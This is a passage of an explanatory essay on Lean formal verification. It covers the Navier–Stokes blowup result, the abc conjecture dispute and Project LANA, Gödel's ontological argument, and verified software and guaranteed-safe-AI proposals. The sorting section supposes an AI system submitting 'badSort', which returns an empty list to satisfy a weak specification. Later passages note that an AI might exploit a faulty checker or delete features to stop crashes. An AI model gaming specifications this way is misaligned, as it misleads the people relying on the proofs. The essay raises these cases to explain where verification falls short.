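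Formalizing the official wording too directly can also produce a statement that is too easy to prove. A proof of any one of the four statements counts, so an obvious formal version is "(A) or (B) or (C) or (D)". *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements, shows that this can be proved without any fluid dynamics. If (A) is false, some fluid with no outside force fails to stay smooth. Zero is a smooth force, so that fluid is an example for (C), and rescaling it gives examples for every other viscosity. Either (A) or (C) must therefore be true, but the prize is for finding out which of the statements hold. The collection's maintainers removed the combined statement in June 2026 and again in September, after it had reappeared, and now state the four separately.

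### From the theorem to the headline

Even when the formal statement is right, a news report can describe a different result. Quanta's headline is accurate, because proving (C) solves the prize problem. Smithsonian Magazine calls the problem a yes-or-no question, to be settled by proving that solutions always stay smooth or by finding one situation in which they don't. The magazine doesn't mention that only the second option allows a force, so a reader would not learn that the September result left the force-free case open.

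Scientific American reported that the equations had been proved "fatally flawed". The theorem shows that they can predict infinite speed, which is impossible in nature. But a few days before the announcement, Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that an example of blowup would not radically change how people model weather or climate. Researchers already know from experience how well their simulations work. The article also says that Lean "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness, which is fair for the formal proof but not for the paper.

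Hales calls the result "Navier-Stokes forced blowup", a name that includes the outside force, which news reports tend to omit. Readers can check a headline against the formal statement or a careful description of it. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository containing the Lean code, describes its main result in one sentence: for every positive viscosity, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which no smooth flow with bounded energy lasts forever. That sentence doesn't mention weather forecasts or fluids without an outside force.

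### Which parts of the paper a reader can rely on

If the Lean proof passes the checks described earlier, a reader can rely on the main theorem as written in Lean, but the paper's version may contain further claims. In OpenAI's paper, the main theorem also includes the claims that the fluid starts at rest and that its velocity stays within a fixed region of space until the blowup. The repository's one-sentence description includes neither detail, so anyone who wants to rely on them should look for a Lean theorem that includes them.

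The same applies to the lemmas. If a lemma has its own Lean theorem, the reader can rely on the Lean version, with its hypotheses and definitions. For Lemma 8.6, that is the estimate with five extra derivatives. Authors can help readers find the Lean version by publishing a list that pairs each numbered result in the paper with the name of its Lean theorem. A specialist can add the paper's versions of the important lemmas to the Comparator challenge, so that a solution would fail if it proved only the estimate with five extra derivatives.

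Everything else in the paper needs the same human review as a paper without Lean code, including lemmas with no Lean counterpart, the steps of the written proofs, and remarks about what the methods could achieve elsewhere. Someone also has to judge whether the paper explains anything. By August 22, Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean-checked proof of blowup for the Euler equations with an outside force. Quanta Magazine quotes Buckmaster calling the first AI-written proof "the most horrendous I have ever read" and apologizing that one of the three papers they released in September was "AI slop".

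## When the definitions or premises are disputed

Mathematicians agree on what the Navier–Stokes equations are, so a valid Lean proof could settle whether a smooth force can make a fluid blow up. Other arguments are controversial because people disagree about how to treat the central objects or whether the premises are true. Mathematicians have disagreed in this way about Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture since 2012, and two groups are now trying to express it in Lean.

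### The abc conjecture

If a and b are positive whole numbers with no common factor greater than 1, and c is their sum, the radical is the product of all the primes that divide a, b or c, with each prime used only once. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, so the radical is 330, which is much larger than 15. For 3 + 125 = 128, the only primes are 2, 3 and 5, because 125 = 5³ and 128 = 2⁷. The radical is 30, which is smaller than 128.

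Triples in which c exceeds the radical are rare, but there are infinitely many. One family is 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ. Since 9ⁿ − 1 is divisible by 8, which contributes only one factor of 2 to the radical, and 9ⁿ contributes only one factor of 3, the radical is at most three quarters of 9ⁿ − 1.

According to the conjecture, c can't exceed the radical by much. More precisely, for every positive ε there is a constant K such that, for every triple, c is less than K times the radical to the power 1 + ε. The constant allows for extreme cases such as 2 + 3¹⁰ · 109 = 23⁵, where the radical is 15,042 and c is 6,436,343, or roughly the radical to the power 1.63.

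The conjecture dates from 1985 and has many consequences. For example, it would imply that Fermat's equation, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, has only finitely many solutions with no common factor across all n ≥ 4. The radical of aⁿbⁿcⁿ is at most abc, which is less than c³, so taking ε = 1/6 gives cⁿ < K · c^3.5, which holds for only finitely many values of c and n.

The conjecture is also easy to state in Lean:

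```
import Mathlib

def ABC : Prop :=
  ∀ ε : ℝ, 0 < ε →                 -- for every positive ε
  ∃ K : ℝ,                         -- there is a constant K such that,
  ∀ a b c : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b →     -- for all positive a and b
    Nat.Coprime a b →              -- with no common factor
    a + b = c →                    -- and with sum c,
    (c : ℝ) < K * (∏ p ∈ (a * b * c).primeFactors, (p : ℝ)) ^ (1 + ε)
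```

The last line compares c with K times a power of the radical. Mathlib defines everything used here, and a reader can check each clause separately. Without `Nat.Coprime a b`, for example, the statement would be false, because when 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹, the radical of abc is 2 however large n is. Mochizuki's supporters and critics agree on the statement of the conjecture.

### The step to Corollary 3.12

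Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, released his inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT) in four papers in August 2012. Quanta Magazine (2018) describes pages of definitions followed by theorems whose proofs amounted to "this follows immediately from the definitions". The number theorist Frank Calegari had heard experts describe the papers as "vast fields of trivialities followed by an enormous cliff of unjustified conclusions".

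The dispute centers on one step in the third paper, from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. Project LANA (2026), a team formed to check the theory in Lean, explains the strategy in an interim report. Number theorists can turn the problem into one about elliptic curves, a type of cubic curve. Each curve has a height h, which is large when the numbers defining the curve are large. The aim is to show that

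N · h ≤ h + C

for some whole number N ≥ 2 and some comparatively small C, which depends on the primes involved. Subtracting h from both sides gives h ≤ C/(N − 1). If N were 5 and C were 20, for example, h could be at most 5.

To get such an inequality, Mochizuki links two copies of the same number system so that x in one corresponds to the Nth power of x in the other. This link preserves multiplication but not addition. For example, when N is 3, 2 · 5 = 10 becomes 2³ · 5³ = 10³, which is true, but 1 + 1 = 2 becomes 1³ + 1³ = 2³, which is false. Heights behave like logarithms, so a height of h on one side corresponds to N · h on the other.

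Treating the two copies as one would therefore give h = N · h, which is impossible unless h is 0. Mochizuki labels the copies to keep them apart. Theorem 3.11 describes how to rebuild information from one copy in a form that also makes sense in the other. This procedure leaves some things undetermined, so its output is a range of possibilities. In Corollary 3.12, Mochizuki concludes that the original height lies within that range, which would give the inequality.

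### Scholze and Stix's objection

In March 2018 Peter Scholze, who later proposed the Liquid Tensor Experiment, and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing this step with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They concluded in their report, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, that "small modifications will not rescue the proof strategy".

Scholze and Stix simplified the theory by treating its many copies of the real numbers as the same. They drew a diagram with two routes from one copy to another. One route leaves a number unchanged, and the other multiplies it by the average of 1², 2², 3² and so on, up to some limit. With three terms, that average is 14/3, or about 4.7. To make the routes agree, you would have to allow an error at least as large as that factor. In the simplified notation above, the inequality would then become something like N · h ≤ N · h + C, which is useless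 because it is true for every h.

Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had changed the theory by removing the distinctions on which it depends. His *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025) illustrates this with addition. If you treat 2 and 3 as the same number, the correct equation 1 + 2 = 3 turns into 1 + 3 = 3, and the error comes from treating them as the same. He adds that Scholze and Stix never proved that their simplified version has any logical relation to his theory. They wrote only that they were confident the missing details would make no difference.

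The example shows that removing labels can create a contradiction, but not that keeping them produces the inequality, which is what Scholze and Stix doubt. By Mochizuki's account, they do not contest Theorem 3.11 but cannot see how to get a bound on heights from it. He is right that their report leaves a gap between the simplified theory and the original. However, someone who claims a theorem has to prove it, and a weakness in the critics' argument would not do that.

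The journal of Mochizuki's own institute accepted the four papers in 2020 and published them in 2021, but the critics did not change their minds. In 2023 the businessman Nobuo Kawakami offered $1 million for a peer-reviewed paper showing an essential defect in the theory.

Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, disagrees with both sides. Joshi agrees with Mochizuki that arithmetic has many distinct versions, but thinks Mochizuki's papers provide no way to exhibit them or establish their properties. Joshi claims to have supplied the missing method in a separate theory that includes Mochizuki's as a special case. *FAQ about the proof of the abc-conjecture* (Joshi, 2025) presents the result as a proof of the conjecture, based on several of Joshi's papers and one by Mochizuki.

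Joshi's approach would meet part of the objection. It is reasonable to ask why anyone should keep two copies apart if they differ only in their labels, but copies that provably differ in some property can't simply be treated as the same. Even so, showing that different versions exist would not prove the inequality. Joshi's work has been criticized too. In his 2025 report, Mochizuki compares a series of preprints that are evidently Joshi's to the hallucinations of ChatGPT.

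### Mochizuki turns to Lean

Mochizuki became interested in Lean in July 2025, when he attended a conference in Tokyo online. That September, the science writer James Douglas Boyd predicted that Lean would not settle the dispute. Boyd expected each side to code its own version, one keeping the copies separate and the other treating them as the same, and then to argue about which was right.

In his October 2025 report, Mochizuki rejects the claim that his basic set-up is contradictory. He argues that Lean is well suited to refuting it, because Lean can check a construction of the set-up, and a contradictory set-up could not exist. He estimates that formalizing the mathematics involved might take several years.

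Both have a point. Once people agree on the definitions, whether a construction exists is a matter of fact. But Lean cannot decide whether Scholze and Stix's simplification captures Mochizuki's argument, because that depends on what a written text means. As Adam Topaz of Project LANA says in ZEN University's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), only mathematicians can judge whether the definitions and statements are formalized correctly.

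By the following spring, Mochizuki had come to value Lean mainly as a way to record his theory precisely and protect it from misinterpretation. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) considers the theory's logic "rather simple" and says that checking it is not his central interest. He describes a vicious circle in which other mathematicians won't study the papers until they have some confidence in the result, but can't gain that confidence without studying them. A short formal summary that a machine can check might break the circle.

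His plan has five stages:

1. Derive Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11.
2. Prove Theorem 3.11, taking the first two papers for granted.
3. Formalize those two papers, taking earlier research for granted.
4. Formalize that research, published between 1995 and 2015.
5. Formalize the numerical estimates in the fourth paper.

In April 2026 his group was early in the first stage. He hoped others would take on the fourth and fifth, perhaps with AI. A complete Lean proof of abc using this approach would need all five stages.

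### What the skeletal code assumes

By then Mochizuki's group had written what he calls skeletal Lean code for part of the first stage. The code starts from a statement he calls "3.11.5" rather than from Theorem 3.11. He created this statement, which does not appear in the four papers, by combining Theorem 3.11 with a remark from the third paper and moving one operation from the proof of Corollary 3.12 into the new statement.

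Statement 3.11.5 provides a procedure that takes a small package of data shared by both copies of the number system, together with some group-theoretic data from one copy. It outputs the range of possibilities from Theorem 3.11, enclosed in a larger region and reduced to a single object whose size can be measured. The code applies this procedure to the q-pilot, the object that represents the original height, and compares the two sizes within one number system. The code takes the procedure as given and covers only the final comparison. In April the group was still writing code for most of the step from Theorem 3.11 to 3.11.5.

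An extreme example shows how much can depend on the starting point. It is not Mochizuki's code, but Lean would accept it:

```
theorem abc_conditional (Thm311_5 Cor312 : Prop)
    (h1 : Thm311_5)               -- the starting point
    (h2 : Thm311_5 → Cor312)      -- the disputed step
    (h3 : Cor312 → ABC) :         -- the rest of the argument
    ABC :=
  h3 (h2 h1)
```

This is a conditional formal proof, which derives a conclusion from claims it takes as hypotheses. Everything difficult is in the hypotheses, and `Thm311_5` and `Cor312` are names that could stand for any two statements. `#print axioms` would still show only Lean's three standard axioms, because hypotheses are part of the theorem, not axioms. Comparator would reject the file as a proof of `ABC` because it proves a different theorem.

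Mochizuki's code is meant to replace `h2` with a proof. The value of that proof depends on how the code defines the two statements. If the formal version of 3.11.5 already contained the comparison that critics doubt, `h2` would be easy to prove, and the difficulty would lie in proving `h1` instead.

Outsiders can't check this because Mochizuki has not released the code. He writes that the code needs more detail first, and that for now its success as a communication tool depends on how well recipients already understand the theory. He also believes it records the logic of the last part of his argument "in a nonnegatable fashion", but the mathematicians he shared it with were less convinced.

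### Project LANA reaches a "wall"

Those mathematicians belong to Project LANA, based at ZEN University in Japan. Preparations began in 2023, and the university announced the project in March 2026. Two of its five core members, Topaz and Johan Commelin, led the Liquid Tensor Experiment. A third is Hoshi, Mochizuki's colleague, whose role is to explain the theory to the others. Kawakami, who offered the prize, supports the project financially. These connections would not affect the validity of a complete Lean proof, but they are relevant when judging the team's opinions.

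In intensive meetings during 2025, the team kept returning to a problem it called the "wall", which it stated precisely in San Diego in February 2026. The package of shared data produces two copies of the real line, which can be matched in two ways. One uses the q-pilot directly, and the other rebuilds the necessary structure from weaker information and depends on a choice, S. Corollary 3.12 would follow if the two matchings were equal for some choice of S. The team has no proof that they are, though it does not consider the claim obviously false.

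Mochizuki's third paper describes the two calculations of the height as "tautologically equivalent". ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) reports that the original papers do not clearly explain why. Preparing the argument for Lean also showed that the term "linked" is vague. Mochizuki relies on the output of his procedure being "linked" to its input by an isomorphism, a correspondence that preserves structure. But any two of the packages in question are isomorphic, so the word adds nothing unless it is defined more narrowly.

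After San Diego, Topaz wrote Lean code for the logic leading up to the wall. Mochizuki's group used it to write its own code for getting past the wall, and discussed the result with Topaz. Project LANA welcomed the exchange but found that the group's code still left the contents of many parts unspecified and that the wall remained. The team's interim report of July 2026 describes the team's own code as released in one passage and as deliberately unpublished in another.

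The same report compares the team's analysis with that of Scholze and Stix. Everyone, including Mochizuki, agrees that the two routes in their diagram give different answers. They disagree about whether his argument uses the diagram. As the team understands it, Mochizuki compares two calculations of one quantity on the same side of the link, while the diagram compares quantities on opposite sides. Before joining the team, Kiran Kedlaya, another core member, concluded that the apparent contradiction came from a miscommunication.

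This partly defends Mochizuki, but it does not supply a proof. Many team members believe that the original paper contains no proof that anyone could formalize, though the team could not agree on this. It has not decided whether it is stuck because of a gap in the argument or in its own understanding. In July it planned to keep talking to Mochizuki and to turn the remaining questions into Lean code.

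### Four possible outcomes

Attempts to formalize a disputed proof can end in several ways, and only one of them would settle whether abc is true:

| Outcome | What it would settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A complete Lean proof of `ABC` from Mathlib alone | The abc conjecture is true | Whether Mochizuki's written argument is valid |
| A Lean proof with disputed claims as hypotheses | abc follows from those claims | Whether the claims are true |
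| A formal refutation of a simplified version | The simplified argument fails | Whether the simplification left out something essential |
| Failure to finish | Nothing | Whether there is a gap, and whether abc is true |

A complete Lean proof would settle whether abc is true, because readers would only have to agree on the few lines that define `ABC`. They could use that definition in a Comparator challenge and run the check. Mochizuki's special objects would be inside the proof, where even a strange definition would not change what the theorem states. Scholze and Mochizuki could both accept the theorem and still disagree about whether the 2012 papers were right. To find out, someone would have to compare the papers with the Lean proof, especially if an AI system had written the proof, since it might have replaced a faulty step with a different argument.

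Conditional proofs are useful when the hypotheses are precise. For example, volunteers could prove Robin's inequality by supplying Alpöge's theorem as the missing hypothesis. A conditional proof of abc could work the same way if its hypotheses were built from definitions that everyone could inspect. Someone could then try to prove or disprove each hypothesis, which isn't possible when the definitions are hidden.

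A formal refutation of Scholze and Stix's simplified version would add very little, since all sides already accept the calculation. Disproving Corollary 3.12 itself would be more significant, but people would first have to agree that the formal version matched the one in the paper. A Lean disproof of `ABC` would avoid that problem and show that Mochizuki's proof contains an error, though not where.

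An unfinished formalization is at first only weak evidence of a gap in the proof, because the work can stall for lack of time, money or expertise. It becomes stronger evidence as those obstacles disappear. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic produced in August 2026 uses 29,511 theorems, so a proof's length is no longer much of a reason for failing to formalize it. But Claude was formalizing mathematics that many number theorists understand, whereas Project LANA is stuck because its members can't find or reconstruct the reason for one step.

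### Alpöge announces a proof of abc

The abc conjecture may be settled without Mochizuki's theory. On December 7, 2026, Alpöge said he had a proof, found with one human colleague and a great deal of help from Claude. He also listed solutions to several other well-known problems about numbers. According to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026), he had so far released only the Lean statements, with `sorry` in place of every proof. He said the work would "be out soon", and Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, also expected the proofs to follow shortly.

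Until they do, a checker has nothing to confirm. Publishing the statements first is still useful, because specialists can examine them in advance and would notice if Alpöge later changed them. His version of abc is stronger than `ABC`. It gives an explicit formula for the constant K, as 鹭羽 (2026) reports in *Claude一口气连破8大世纪猜想，横扫数论界*. A short additional proof could derive `ABC` from the stronger statement, so readers who only want to know whether abc is true won't have to judge that formula.

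If the proof passes, abc will be a theorem, and the argument about Corollary 3.12 will be about whether Mochizuki had also proved it.

### Gödel's ontological argument

Sometimes there is no undisputed statement to fall back on. Kurt Gödel left notes, dated 1970, containing an argument that God necessarily exists. The logician Dana Scott wrote a slightly different version, which starts from a notion of "positive" properties. Gödel and Scott do not define "positive" but lay down five axioms about it:

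1. For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
2. If a positive property necessarily implies another property, that one is positive too.
3. Being God-like, which means having every positive property, is positive.
4. Positive properties are necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

The first two axioms imply that any positive property could belong to something. An impossible property implies every property, including its own negation, so if it were positive, its negation would be positive too, contradicting the first axiom. The third axiom then implies that a God-like being is possible, and the remaining axioms imply that if such a being is possible, one necessarily exists.

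That part uses the idea of an essence, which in Scott's version is a property that a thing has and that necessarily implies all its other properties. A thing has necessary existence if, in every possible world, something has each of its essences. Being God-like turns out to be an essence of any God-like being, and by the fifth axiom such a being has necessary existence. So if a God-like being exists in one possible world, one exists in every possible world.

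In 2013 the computer scientists Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo checked the argument by computer. They translated its talk of possible worlds into ordinary higher-order logic. In this translation, a statement is true or false at each world, and "necessarily" means true at every world that is possible from the current one. This let them use automated provers to search for proofs and the proof assistants Isabelle and Coq to check the argument.

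The provers established that Scott's version is valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the axioms. They also showed that it works with a weaker assumption about possibility than philosophers had usually made, namely that whenever one world is possible from another, the second is also possible from the first.

A program that searches for examples confirmed that Scott's axioms are consistent. All five hold, for instance, in a single possible world that contains only a pebble, if a property counts as positive exactly when the pebble has it. The pebble is then God-like, because it has every positive property. Consistency is therefore a very weak requirement for a set of axioms.

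Gödel's original axioms did not even achieve that. His definition of essence left out the requirement that a thing must have the property in question. An automated prover called LEO-II discovered that this makes the axioms contradictory, a result that Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo explained in 2016. The contradiction takes three steps:

- Consider the property of being different from oneself. Nothing can have it, so it implies every property and counts as an essence of everything.
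- Necessary existence is positive, so something in some possible world could have it.
- Every essence of that thing must then belong to something, so something must be different from itself.

Scott had already restored the missing requirement, but nobody seems to have noticed that the original was inconsistent.

The provers also confirmed an objection that the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had raised in 1987. Scott's axioms imply that everything true is necessarily true, a result called modal collapse. Suppose it rained today. A God-like being then has the property of existing in a world where it rained today. Its essence implies all its properties, including that one, and a God-like being exists in every possible world. So it rained today in every possible world, and the weather could not have been otherwise. The same reasoning applies to every human decision. Later versions of the argument,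 including C. Anthony Anderson's, change the axioms to avoid this.

These results show that if you accept Scott's axioms, you have to accept both the conclusion and modal collapse. But the provers could not establish that the axioms are true, so they did not show that God exists, although some news headlines in 2013 suggested otherwise.

More computing won't change that. Every term in `ABC` has an agreed definition, so somebody can hope to prove it without disputed hypotheses. Gödel's theorem depends on axioms about a word he never defined. You could supply a definition that makes the axioms provable, as with the pebble, but then people would disagree about whether the theorem was still about God.

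## Checking software and other machine reasoning

A Lean proof can come from anyone, because the people who rely on it trust the checker and not the author. Some computer scientists want to extend this arrangement to software and to the decisions of AI systems. People would act on an AI system's program, plan or conclusion only if it came with a proof that a simple checker accepted. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models suit this arrangement even if they "hallucinate nonsense", since the model only has to try again when the checker rejects a proof.

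In software verification, a specification takes the place of the theorem. It is a formal statement of what a program or system is supposed to do. Most programs have no specification until someone decides to verify them.

### Programs that carry their own proofs

Suppose you want to run a stranger's program without letting it read other programs' memory. Your computer can work through the code and list the conditions that would make it safe. If one line reads entry i of a list of ten numbers, for example, i must be between 0 and 9 whenever the program reaches that line. The stranger has to attach a proof of every condition, and your computer checks the proofs before it runs the program. Since the conditions come from the code you are about to run, an attacker can't substitute a proof about a different program.

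George Necula developed this method, called proof-carrying code, in a 1998 thesis. Proofs were hard to find, so early uses covered simple properties such as type safety. A type-safe program never treats text as a number, for instance.

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argue that AI can now find much harder proofs. They would also extend the proof requirement from programs to machines, so that secure hardware in a drone, a DNA synthesizer or a data-center chip would check a proof of safety before allowing an action. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it, and spread it with drones. Their proposal would block the plan at each stage, because the design software, the synthesizer and the drones would all need proofs that nobody could supply.

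Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep control of the specifications, with AI helping to check that nothing is missing. They see this as the only route to a guarantee, because an AI system "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood", however intelligent it becomes. The soundness bugs of 2026 show that it might still get a faulty checker to accept a false statement. Even a perfect checker could not establish whether the proof was about the right thing.

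### A model, a specification and a proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) gives a general definition of such guarantees, in which a guaranteed safe AI system needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system's surroundings behave, including how they respond to the system's actions. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification if the world behaves like the model. Its result can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

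For example, a specification might require that a drone never leave a farm. The world model might include the assumptions that the drone never moves faster than 15 meters per second through the air, that the wind never exceeds 20 meters per second, and that the drone lands within 10 seconds of an emergency signal. After the signal, the drone can travel at most (15 + 20) × 10 = 350 meters. A controller that sends the signal as soon as the drone is 350 meters from the boundary therefore meets the specification.

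A proof assistant can check that argument. It can't check that the wind stays below 20 meters per second, or that the farmer who asked for the guarantee cared only about keeping the drone on the farm. A drone that frightens the cows without leaving the farm still meets the specification.

A world model can also leave out most of the world. The calculation behind this guarantee needs a maximum wind speed but no forecast of each gust. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such deliberate overestimates where feasible, and say that the level of detail needed depends on the specification.

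Doubts about the model limit how far a probabilistic guarantee can be trusted. Suppose the verifier shows that a violation has probability at most p if the model is right, and the model has probability q of being wrong. The overall probability of a violation is then at most q + (1 − q)p. If p is one in a million and q is 1%, this bound is just over 1%. Reducing p to zero would barely lower it, but better wind measurements could lower it substantially by reducing q.

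### A sorting program that returns nothing

Some specifications are wrong even when there is hardly any world to model. Suppose somebody wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order, with repeated numbers allowed. An AI system could submit this:

```
import Mathlib

def badSort (input : List ℕ) : List ℕ := []

theorem badSort_ordered (input : List ℕ) :
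    (badSort input).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := by simp [badSort]
```

`badSort` returns the empty list for every input. The theorem states that the output is in order, meaning that each number is at most as large as every number after it. The empty list has no numbers, so it meets this condition, and Lean accepts the proof.

The specification doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. It should require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, in which every number appears as often as before. Requiring only that each number in one list also appear in the other would let a program turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 by dropping the repeated 3. Together with the condition about order, the rearrangement requirement allows only one output for each list of numbers, so no wrong answer can pass.

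A program that meets its specification may still be useless. The specification doesn't limit the running time, so a program could try every arrangement of the list until it found one in order. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 77 years. The specification also wouldn't determine the order of two emails from the same day if the list contained emails to sort by date.

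One ordinary test would have exposed `badSort`, because it returns nothing when given 3, 1, 2. But a program can pass every test and still fail on the next input. David Dalrymple points out in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, because the program has to be correct in every case. This applies only to what the specification requires, and tests may be the only protection for anything it omits.

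### Gaps in real specifications

The compression library lean-zip has a more demanding specification. *Who Watches the Watchers* quotes one of the library's main theorems, that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte gives back the original. Most people want this from a compression library, but two programs that left the data unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, so by itself it doesn't show that the library makes anything smaller. It also doesn't cover damaged files or files that another program compressed.

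In the post's experiment, a Claude agent spent a weekend attacking lean-zip with fuzzing tools, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and look for crashes. The agent found no memory vulnerabilities in the verified code in 105 million runs. This is good evidence that the proofs are worth having, but the tests can't replace them, because there are about 4.3 billion possible four-byte inputs alone, far more than 105 million runs could cover.

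Auditors have counted unfaithful statements in several mathematics collections, but measurements of how often software specifications are wrong are harder to find. Some evidence comes from CLEVER, a benchmark in which an AI system reads an English description of a small program and writes a Lean specification for it. The scoring accepts a specification only if it is equivalent to a reference specification. According to the research summary site ScienceToStartup, Claude Code wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems in one evaluation, but CLEVER's scoring accepted only 81.3%.

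The 17.5% gap may include reasonable specifications, because an English description can leave cases open, such as what a program that finds the largest number in a list should return when the list is empty. One specification might require 0 and another an error message, and both would be reasonable but not equivalent. CLEVER's problems are also short exercises, so neither figure gives an error rate for the specification of a bank's payment system.

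An AI system can also prove things about an inaccurate copy of the program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had Claude formalize one of the company's software packages, mostly in Lean, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, call the result good news but distinguish finding bugs from showing that the code is correct. If the Lean version leaves out something the real program does, a proof about the Lean version doesn't cover it. But a suspected bug is easy to confirm by running the real program.

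In the late 1970s, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against program verification. They said people trust theorems because mathematicians discuss, simplify and reuse the proofs, and that proofs about programs would be too long and dull for this to happen. Gavran (2026) revisits their argument in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, now that AI has made engineers enthusiastic about verification. The three were right that people would not read the proofs, but a program can check them instead. Their objection now applies mainly to specifications, which people still need to read.

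Verified software has few readers too. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) observes that people used to assume a verified compiler or operating system had a meaningful specification, because its developers had staked their reputations on years of work, reviewers had studied it, and other researchers had built on it. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand. He would like people to stop using that phrase and instead name the properties they have proved.

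### Proofs about 123 libraries

seL4, the core of an operating system, is the usual example of how much verification used to cost. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the figures as 20 person-years of work and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code in the programming language C. That is 23 lines of proof for each line of code, and about 435 lines of verified code per person per year.

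In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which other programs use for jobs such as reading files. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the libraries' compiled code. The libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes generated data to part of the library.

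The team turned each of these fuzz tests, which look for an input that makes the program fail, into a specification that no such input exists. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems show that, for each of the 239 entry points, the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). People had already written the tests for another purpose, so Claude could not choose an easy specification.

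OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines in the proof assistant Rocq. Keles reports a billion lines, but the two may have counted different things. OpenNET also reports that a compiled program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction.

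The search for proofs also turned up hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including one in the libexpat library that let certain inputs overflow a region of memory. Claude prepared fixes for the bugs. When a proof attempt fails because the theorem is false, the point where it fails often shows where the bug is.

This is a much larger collection of software than seL4, but the theorems are weaker. seL4's developers proved that the C code does what a detailed specification requires. The Anthropic theorems rule out certain failures but don't establish that a library gives the right answers. A library that decoded every picture as a black square could satisfy them. So could a program that ignored its input and exited immediately, which is the same weakness that allowed `badSort` to pass.

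An existing library is clearly not such a program, but the weakness becomes more serious when an AI system may edit the code as well as prove theorems about it, because removing a feature is one way to stop a crash. People who adopt Claude's fixes should therefore review them and run the library's ordinary tests. OpenNET also reports a stronger result, a proof that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows the format's published standard, so wrong output would violate the theorem.

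The guarantee also does not rule out crashes on inputs of 64 megabytes or more, or in parts of the library that the entry points never use. The theorems describe programs compiled for RISC-V chips and running in a formal model of the chip and the Linux operating system. Most laptops use x86 chips, which need a different compiled version of each library, so the theorems do not directly cover the copy on a typical reader's machine.

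A large benefit of working with compiled code is that nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, took the same approach to x86, whose instructions are harder to model. Leip's team published what it believes is the first start-to-finish proof of a complete Linux program of a common type on those chips.

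*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of Signal, a widely used messaging app, down to the machine instructions. Proofs about encryption usually assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve. Nobody has proved these assumptions, so they belong to the world model, and a reader should look for them in the theorem.

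### Guaranteed safe AI in 2026

The largest test of the wider proposal is Safeguarded AI, a program of ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple designed the program, which began in mid-2024. One aim was to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as controlling power grids. Another was to build agreement that powerful AI systems should operate only through a "gatekeeper", which would let their output through if it came with such a guarantee.

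By 2026 the program had given up on the second aim as a near-term goal. Nora Ammann, who now directs the program, wrote in the May 2026 update to its plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely than before. The program also moved £18 million from training specialized AI models to building tools that any AI system can use. Dalrymple had decided in November 2025 that general AI models would soon have most of the necessary abilities, and had expected to reject every team that applied to develop those abilities. Dalrymple has since become a technical advisor to the program, which ends in late 2027.

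The program now begins with cybersecurity, where it can build on seL4. In an earlier American military research project, attackers tried for a long time to break into systems, including a helicopter, that used seL4 and other verified components, but they did not breach those components. Dalrymple's first idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control from attacks over the internet.

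This is a sensible retreat from controlling powerful AI to making its targets harder to attack. The original plan required companies to put their most capable systems behind a gatekeeper even when competitors did not. Verifying a firewall requires no international agreement, and the verified firewall would also protect against human attackers.

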